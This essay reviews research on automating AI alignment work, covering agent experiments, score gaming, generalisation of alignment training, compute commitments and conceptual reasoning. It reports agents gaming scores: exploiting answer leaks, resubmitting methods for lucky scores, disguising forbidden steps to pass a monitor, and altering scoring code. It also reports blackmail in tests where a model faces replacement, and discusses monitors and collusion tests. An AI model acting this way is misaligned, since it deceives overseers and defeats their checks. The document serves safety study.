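Chen and colleagues tested whether people could still help by telling agents where to start. They ran the agents 30 times with a human idea and 30 times without one. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it for something better. Both sets of runs did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped a great deal in the earlier experiment.

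One possible reason is that the later agents started with a survey of published methods, which already gave them plenty of directions to try. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score from 29% to 21%, and preventing the agents from reading each other's results lowered it from 23% to 17%. So the agents did seem to benefit from human ideas, but ones that people had already published. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help.

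The agents also mostly stayed close to that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. This way of working suits well-studied failures, but the survey would help much less with a failure that nobody has written about.

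The researchers got less conventional methods when they required novelty. In two extra runs, an agent could proceed only if an AI judge considered its method novel enough. On the judge's scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the conventional ones. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking did much better than the conventional one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

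This is weak evidence that agents can produce unfamiliar ideas without losing performance, because there were only two runs and an AI judge's novelty ratings are imprecise. But if the ratings are roughly right, the agents' conventional choices were partly a habit that researchers could change, not only a limit on what the agents could think of.

### A model that trained a slightly stronger one

In all these tests, a strong model was fixing much weaker ones. Developers who automate alignment would want each model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index. The unfinished version had had some initial training for good behaviour, but not most of what Anthropic does before release.

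Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together for about 60 hours and tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's score in the Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more.

The result is encouraging because the agent didn't need to be more capable than the model it was training. But Sonnet 5 chose data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit checked for only ten failures. Full alignment training also has to work in situations that no audit has covered, so Chen and colleagues say that the finding doesn't apply to alignment overall. They also didn't test whether the improvements in any of their experiments would last through a long period of further reinforcement learning on other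 tasks, which a new model would normally go through.

### Attempts to game the scores

In both studies, agents sometimes raised their scores without doing what the researchers wanted. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents found patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, so the student didn't have to learn from its teacher. Others exploited being able to request scores without limit. The researchers predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found more. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat task for the main result because it was the hardest to game.

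Testing a method on somewhat different data is a common safeguard, but it sometimes failed here because the patterns the agents had exploited in mathematics and programming also appeared in the harder questions set aside for testing. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

The later study had stricter controls. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Another AI model reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents also tried to disguise a forbidden step so that it would pass review. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and it was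 a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

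Capabilities researchers have to deal with gaming too, since an agent can find a shortcut on a programming benchmark just as easily. But users will soon notice if a new model is bad at programming. If a shortcut only makes a model look honest, people may not find out until the dishonesty does harm, so alignment researchers probably have to spend more of their time checking for shortcuts.

### Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety projects

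Anthropic's agents worked in environments that researchers had built for them. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt also describes trying to automate small empirical safety projects with a more general system that coordinated several agents and could take on different kinds of tasks.

At first the agents often left out large parts of a project and treated it as finished. Greenblatt got around most of this by improving the instructions and changing how the system assigned work. The biggest remaining obstacle was judgment, as the agents made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't.

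Even so, the system could complete substantial parts of fairly straightforward projects, work that would take a person without AI between a day and a few weeks. To make up for the agents' poor choices, Greenblatt often had them do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, which added a lot of work of little value. Like the brute-force approach in Anthropic's experiments, this helps only if a person or a test can pick out the useful results.

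Greenblatt suspected that some of the apparent stupidity came from how companies train their models, which may reward them for appearing to finish a task. That would be easier to fix than a real lack of judgment. Greenblatt expected that AI would soon often be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research.

These are one person's impressions of models that have since had several successors, and Greenblatt doesn't describe the projects in enough detail for anyone else to judge the results. But they suggest why Anthropic's agents did so well. When a reliable score shows that a method has failed, an agent's poor judgment wastes only one attempt. On an ordinary project, the agent may carry on with the failed method and report that it worked.

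### Whether a better score means a better-behaved model

The agents were judged by benchmarks and audits, but people care about how a model behaves in untested situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that two kinds of training can produce almost the same score on one test but have different effects elsewhere.

They studied tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma. For example, the model might learn that a company plans to replace it, and also find information that it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples:

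| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these dilemmas and explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

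The last two rows look equally good on these tests, but in the researchers' broader automated audit, the model trained to give advice did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in these audits. They consider such training risky because it can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

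This weakens part of Leike's evidence that alignment looks solvable, the near-zero rate of blackmail since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Opus 4.5 had the newer kinds of training, so its low score is better evidence that its behaviour had really improved.

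Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to have made a large difference. To produce the examples of advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, though few of the documents closely resembled the test. On a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

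The researchers preferred training on advice to training that imitated the test because they thought blackmail was a symptom of a broader problem, and they wanted to address the cause. An agent that had only the score for the fictional dilemmas would have had no reason to prefer advice, except that it needed less data. The researchers' choice relied on a judgment about what the test represented, the kind of decision Bowkis and colleagues worry about leaving to agents.

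Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem by using several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and the audits, so their results are stronger evidence than a single improved score would be. But the audits tested for the same behaviour as the benchmarks, only in new situations. A method could pass every benchmark and audit and still make the model worse in some other way. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training meant to make a model more consistent can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. For that reason, when Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, they rejected methods that made any of them worse.

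Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that generalized well and many that didn't. Lindsey's account suggests that the successes are not yet typical, even at a company that knows about them. Until researchers can predict which improvements will generalize, they have to test each of the agents' methods widely, and a count of successful methods doesn't include the time this takes.

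### What a fair comparison with capabilities research would need

These experiments make it hard to argue that AI can't do alignment research. They don't settle whether AI helps alignment research less than capabilities research, because neither of Anthropic's studies gave the same agents a capabilities problem. The agents' method would suit a capabilities problem equally well, so the results fit Cotton-Barratt's expectation that AI will automate experiments in both fields at around the same time.

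Greenblatt comes closest to a comparison, having also used the same system on the AI research task described earlier. The system made progress worth a few days to a little over a week, which was within the range for the safety projects, but the research task was harder. Greenblatt presumes that the experience with safety projects would carry over to capabilities research that doesn't need expensive experiments. That would imply no great difference between the fields for such work.

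A proper test would give the same agents problems from both fields, with the same computing power and time. People would also work on the problems and could learn from their results. Because the fields have no common unit of progress, researchers could measure how long people take to reach a given result with and without agents.

That measurement would have to include the work before and after the search for a method. In this invented example, the search takes 30 days without AI and 2 days with it in both fields, but the alignment researchers spend longer building measures and checking results:

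| Project | Building measures | Search without AI | Search with AI | Checking | Total without AI | Total with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 days | 30 days | 2 days | 5 days | 45 days | 17 days | 2.6 |
| Capabilities | 3 days | 30 days | 2 days | 2 days | 35 days | 7 days | 5.0 |

The agents are equally good at the searches in the alignment and capabilities projects, but the capabilities project speeds up almost twice as much. Anthropic's experiments measured what happens during the search. If alignment researchers could reuse one set of benchmarks for many projects, most of the difference in speedup would disappear.

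The choice of problems would matter just as much. Anthropic's agents could try many methods because each needed only half an hour of training and a quick test. In 48 hours, one agent has time for at most 96 training runs. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days, the agent can observe it only once in that time. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures will often be this slow to appear, and warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Capabilities researchers who want models to do longer tasks will face some of the same delay, so a fair test would need both quick and slow problems from each field.

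## What could close the gap

Alignment researchers can increase their speedup, S = 1/(n + (1 − n)/k), by lowering n, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, or by raising k, the number of times faster AI makes the rest. With more computing power or more agents, they can also run more projects at once, which the formula leaves out because it describes a single project.

In the invented example from the first section, the alignment project had a speedup of 2.2 and the capabilities project 3.6. Doubling k from 10 to 20 would raise the alignment speedup only to 2.3. With k still at 10, it would rise to 2.7 if AI could speed up 10 of the 40 days of work it couldn't before. For alignment to keep pace through resources alone, its resources would have to grow relative to those of capabilities research by a factor of 1.6, or 2.7 if progress grew only with the square root of resources.

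| Cause of the lag | Proposal | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | Benchmarks and deliberately flawed test models | Lowers n, because agents can search for solutions |
| Fuzzy tasks | Generalisation from easier tasks, or scalable oversight | Lowers n, because agents can do some of the judging |
| Thin data | Publishing notes and failed experiments | Raises k, and lowers n if agents learn judgment from them |
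| Scarce ideas | Detailed research proposals | Moves part of n to before the new models arrive |
| Slow adoption | Shared tools and pipelines | Lowers n to what current AI allows, and raises k |
| Unequal resources | Reserved computing power | Resources |
| Unequal resources | Earlier access to new models | Raises k and lowers n for a while |
| Weak judgment in models | Better conceptual reasoning | Lowers n, possibly in both fields |

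### Benchmarks and deliberately flawed models

Wehner's forecast put safety research furthest behind on feedback, so *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends turning more safety problems into ones that can be scored. One way is to build model organisms. Researchers might train a model to lie about one subject, then check whether a detection method finds the lie. They know the right answer because they put the flaw there, so agents can try many methods and keep the best. Wehner also suggests simulated workplaces in which one AI tries to get a harmful action past another's safeguards.

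Anthropic's experiments show that agents can make quick progress once people have built a way to score the work. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, and somebody has to judge how much results on planted flaws reveal about natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will eventually design the scoring methods too. A mistake in a scoring method would carry over into every study that tried to improve the score.

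In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Hobbhahn expects that people will have to choose among thousands of AI proposals with little time to understand each. They would need measures that are hard to game and staff dedicated to working out how a model might be gaming them, and that staff time counts toward n.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a harder kind of benchmark, for tasks with no single right answer, such as giving research advice. Scores should not rise just because companies use more computing power or train models on more tasks with checkable answers. The institute also wants realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Work on those problems would be less likely to duplicate what companies will achieve anyway.

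### Training agents on work without a score

Human approval is an unreliable guide on hard, fuzzy tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on related tasks that are easier to check and relying on the skill to generalise to the harder ones.

In their example, developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can check its predictions. An agent that predicts well may have learned what makes models lie.

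The agent may also have learned only how models behave in those tests, which may not measure honesty very well. Developers can't easily find out, because they would have to judge the agent's own experiments. They chose the easier task because they couldn't do that reliably. They need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge work on the real task.

Some people expect models to get better at fuzzy tasks as companies train them on a wider range of checkable ones, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues think writing is weak evidence because most people can recognise good writing, so companies can train models on human ratings of it.

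Scalable oversight is meant to give people a better way to judge AI agents' work. Companies could start by choosing and training reviewers more carefully, or by requiring agents to point out their most important decisions. More ambitious methods break a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, for instance, the dispute should come down to one step that a person can check.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two unsolved problems with these methods. Some of the smaller questions still need judgment, such as how well results from a model organism apply to the next model. Breaking up the task helps only if people judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

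The other problem is combining the answers. Debate works like a proof, in which the conclusion holds if every step does. But a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors may be correlated. In the earlier example of ten papers that share an assumption, people could judge every paper correctly and still underestimate the risk thirtyfold. No existing method handles this satisfactorily.

Researchers can test possible solutions on questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts, with and without AI help, judge work that experts can grade. They also suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends. In another proposed experiment, one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI assistance. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, at least among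 the kinds that agents hide on request.

Such experiments are partly checkable, so agents could run many of them. Carlsmith recommends first automating the alignment research that people can check, then using it to help automate the rest. If this works, a high k now would lead to a lower n later. If the remaining problems need insight that more experiments don't provide, n will stay the same.

### Publishing notes and failed experiments

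Wehner suggests that safety researchers supply what finished papers leave out by publishing internal notes and failed experiments, and by recording and transcribing their brainstorming sessions. Funders could pay them to do it. Developers could then train models on this material or give it to an agent along with a task.

Training will probably help more than adding material to the prompt, since models working in rare programming languages gained little from documentation in the prompt. Nobody has shown that research notes make an agent better at alignment. Bowkis and colleagues describe an experiment that could test part of this. Researchers would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a completed project, then compare its next steps with what people did. The records would be useful for testing agents even if they were poor training data.

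Collecting the material may not take long. In a forum discussion of similar proposals, one commenter pointed out that most organisations already keep their old drafts and meeting notes. The commenter expected security to be the bigger obstacle and thought it might lead each organisation to train a model on its own records. That would mostly help organisations large enough to train one.

Publication also has a risk specific to safety research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* mentions a colleague's worry that future AI systems will read what safety researchers publish. A model that has read how people plan to catch it misbehaving may be harder to catch. Researchers could leave out the details of tests, though an agent learning from the research may need those details most.

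### Proposals that agents can carry out

Wehner and Hobbhahn recommend that researchers spend more of their time writing detailed project proposals. A person would choose the question, define the measures and explain what each result would mean, and an agent would do the rest. Researchers can start writing these proposals before agents are good enough to carry them out.

Starting early lets people do more of the human work before time is short, though it doesn't reduce the total. Suppose researchers complete 15 of the alignment project's 40 unaccelerated days before a new model arrives. The project then takes 25 + 6 = 31 days from that point, compared with 46 if they had waited.

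Postponing projects that are mostly engineering may also help. One group of safety researchers gives the example of a large project that would take seven months now. A team might do better to write the proposal, complete ten small projects in six months, and then finish the large one in two months with better agents. This plan depends on agents improving fast enough, which is uncertain.

Hobbhahn thinks proposals suit research that can be split into many independent projects. They work less well when each question depends on the last answer, because nobody can write the next proposal until they see the previous result. Anthropic's agents also did no better with human ideas than without them, though proposals may be more useful on problems with little literature to survey.

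Someone on the forum LessWrong suggested going further by collecting every experiment idea posted there and having AI carry out all the ones that look feasible. A commenter replied that this wouldn't advance alignment much, because people need to make a lot of conceptual progress before they know which experiments matter. If that is right, writing more proposals like the current ones would increase the number of results faster than it improved understanding.

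### Tools ready before the next model

AI doesn't speed up work until people use it. If the alignment team in the example uses its agents for only half of the 60 days of work the agents could do, the project takes 40 + 30 + 3 = 73 days, and the speedup drops from 2.2 to 1.4.

Hobbhahn wants safety teams to build pipelines that improve on the day a new model comes out, as some programming tools do. One such pipeline would supply a trusted monitor, a model that checks another model for signs of sabotage. The team would prepare tests in advance for whether the new model deliberately underperforms and whether it would collude with the model it monitors. When the new model comes out, the team would run the tests and, if the model passes, use it in procedures that are already running.

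Small tools may help too. The researchers who suggested postponing large projects found in 2025 that coding agents made only minor errors with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but often misunderstood how interpretability libraries worked. They proposed that agents write guides based on their own mistakes. They also proposed ready-made test environments in which an agent can edit only certain files, because some agents had altered the scoring code while trying to fix a bug. They expected these tools to be of little benefit to capabilities research, whose main libraries the models already knew well. They published sample guides but didn't measure how much these helped, and models have improved a lot since.

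A tool may not be useful for long. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the top human safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is to gain a few months before then, so that each model can help make the next one safer.

Software alone won't be enough if people keep working as before. *Building AI Research Fleets* compares research automation with the industrial revolution, when manufacturers divided the craft into repeatable steps for an assembly line instead of building mechanical craftsmen. Research groups may likewise have to reorganise their work around what agents do well. Greenblatt once estimated, optimistically, that a year of research at three times the normal speed and another at ten times would add 11 years of progress, but that about half of that might be lost to slow adoption, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work.

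Wehner is most enthusiastic about building tools for automated safety research, because doing so reveals practical problems that others can then fix. Wehner accepts a significant risk that these tools will also speed up capabilities research, but expects safety research to benefit much more.

### Promises of computing power

AI companies could also give safety research a fixed share of their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The extra computing power for safety research can come from either of the other two uses. Taking it from capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers have to wait longer for better models.

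With Gan's baseline settings, moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

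OpenAI made the best-known commitment of this kind. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported, based on half a dozen sources, that the team never received that computing power and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

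The promise was also vague. According to a source quoted by Quartz, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even on the more generous reading, the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's total doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the commitment. One critic objected that the announcement had clearly promised the computing power to Superalignment, and that nobody had understood it to cover other safety work.

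No AI company appears to have reserved a fixed share of its computing power for alignment research and shown that it used that share as planned. Anthropic has at least published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, but the estimate doesn't commit it to a future share. OpenAI said in August that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring may make its current models safer to use, but it isn't research on aligning later ones.

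ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a promise with a clear trigger. ECI is an index of overall AI capability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Companies would commit to spending 25% of their computing power on safety by the time a model reaches 205, and more after that. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. ptd admits that the assumptions behind the threshold are heavily simplified and that 25% wouldn't be enough, but thinks companies might accept it and so set a precedent.

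Outsiders would need a way to check such a promise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company logs every job that runs on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it and which model it used, and then publishes the share of compute that went to each kind of work. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers get 51%.

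Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat, but they estimate that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more honestly could count as either alignment or capabilities research, so a company could meet its target partly by relabeling its work.

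Extra computing power would let agents try more methods on a benchmark or run longer experiments, but it would do less for conceptual questions.

### Earlier access to new models

Wehner suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Hobbhahn would also give early access to trusted outside teams that work on defences, for example against cyberattacks. No company appears to have publicly committed to using new models for safety research before capabilities research.

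A one-month head start may not help safety researchers much. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and doubles the speed of work in both fields. In each six-month period, capabilities researchers work at the old speed for all six months, while safety researchers work at the old speed for five months and at double speed for one. Safety researchers therefore get seven months' work done instead of six, a gain of 17%. By comparison, the capabilities project's speedup in the earlier example was 64% larger than the alignment project's. A longer head start would help more, but it would set the company back further if its rivals didn't wait.

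Researchers would also be using the model when people know least about it. Hobbhahn would allow early use only with some reason to think it is safe, so testing would take up part of the month.

Safety researchers disagree about how much limited access to models holds them back. One advocate of building safety tools outside the AI companies thinks outsiders get new models soon enough but lack the infrastructure to use even current ones, and that building it could take more than two years. But a LessWrong user reported that the restrictions on AI research in one of Anthropic's recent models triggered so often that the user gave up on it for safety experiments.

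### Making AI better at conceptual reasoning

Companies could also improve the abilities that alignment research needs most. Wehner lists philosophical thinking, forecasting and identifying threats. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a fuller case. It assumes that people will eventually have to leave most safety research and strategy to AI, perhaps in a hurry, so the AI would need good judgment on confusing questions where nobody can check its answers.

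A general improvement in capability would give a model some of this judgment, but would also make it better at deceiving people if it were misaligned. If developers improved conceptual reasoning separately, they could do the work with a less capable model, which would be less likely to scheme and easier to control. Redwood Research also expects this kind of work to benefit more from extra labour, relative to computing power, than capabilities research does. It should therefore become relatively easier as AI labour becomes plentiful.

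The plan depends on companies stopping at the less capable model. A company that kept scaling until a fixed date would end up with a model just as powerful as before and somewhat better at strategy.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tried to measure the ability. Their index combines three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
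|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position, for comparison with expert ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent with each other | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions involving predictions or copies of itself | 20% | 100 |

A model fails a consistency check if, for example, it rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The best possible score on LMCA is below 100 because the experts don't fully agree. The weighted average of the three limits is 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, and random guessing would score 0.

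Scores on the conceptual reasoning benchmark have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, even though companies mostly train for other things. This weakens the claim that improving conceptual reasoning requires special effort. But Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many other benchmarks and not on this one, which suggests that conceptual reasoning doesn't always improve with general capability.

The index may be a poor measure of how well a model does research. One researcher, Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments in LMCA, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Cooper. The index tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, but not yet how well it can produce one. Nobody has shown that a model with a higher score does better alignment research.

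### Whether capabilities research would gain as much

In an essay on LessWrong, a critic of this approach argues that many of the same model faults hold back both alignment and capabilities research. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these faults would speed up both fields and leave less time for everything else, including campaigns for a pause in AI development.

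The critic also doubts that improvements stay narrow. Telling a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models, which are better at almost everything. Even if a technique made models better only at philosophy, a company could adapt it to other subjects.

The invented projects show how much spillover it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose better conceptual reasoning lets AI take over 10 of the alignment project's 40 unaccelerated days and some of the capabilities project's 20.

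| Days AI takes over in capabilities | Alignment speedup | Capabilities speedup | Capabilities speedup divided by alignment speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 2.17 | 3.57 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 2.70 | 3.57 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 3.95 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 2.70 | 4.42 | 1.64 |

If the spillover reaches about six days, alignment gains nothing relative to capabilities, even though AI has taken over more alignment work. The capabilities project starts with less work that AI hasn't sped up, so removing a day of that work makes more difference.

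Even a relative gain may not be enough. Another researcher imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. People can split 900 of them into separate five-year projects, but the other 100 consist of four 25-year projects in which each step depends on the one before. Extra researchers can't shorten those four projects, so work that brings powerful AI closer could do more harm than good. AI might shorten the long projects by speeding up each step, but only if it can do the thinking they require.

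A defender of the approach replied to the LessWrong essay that spillover is probably small. Capabilities researchers had told the defender that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far, apart from pre-training and a few other exceptions. By analogy, one of the last speakers of Ainu could greatly improve a model's Ainu without making it much better at anything else. Companies also work so hard on automating AI research that outsiders would add little. The defender was more worried about abilities that nobody is deliberately training, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that control a model.

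Oesterheld, who helped create the index, describes a research project for trainees in MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*. He concedes there that many skills useful for safety also create risk. Examples include coding and some kinds of forecasting, which companies already have strong reasons to improve. This favours working on subjects further from AI research, such as moral philosophy, though these may also be further from the decisions alignment researchers have to make.

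The critic thinks trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. People have to trust an AI before they leave important alignment research to it, and current models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them. The critic would rather work on those faults directly. The defender answers that today's models are aligned well enough to be useful, so making them more competent will help as long as they stay that way.

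One commenter ranked computing power and access to models above everything else that automated safety research needs, arguing that they matter in the widest range of possible futures and carry less risk of speeding up capabilities. Chips used for safety experiments are not available for capabilities research, whereas anyone working on capabilities can copy a better training method. But only AI companies and governments can redirect the chips, while outside researchers can build a benchmark or a dataset without permission.

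The critic said that examples of a narrow ability improving through a method with no wider use would settle part of the dispute. Researchers could look for such an example by training a model on conceptual arguments, then testing it on the index and on a set of capabilities research tasks. If only the index score rose, the critic's main objection would be much weaker.
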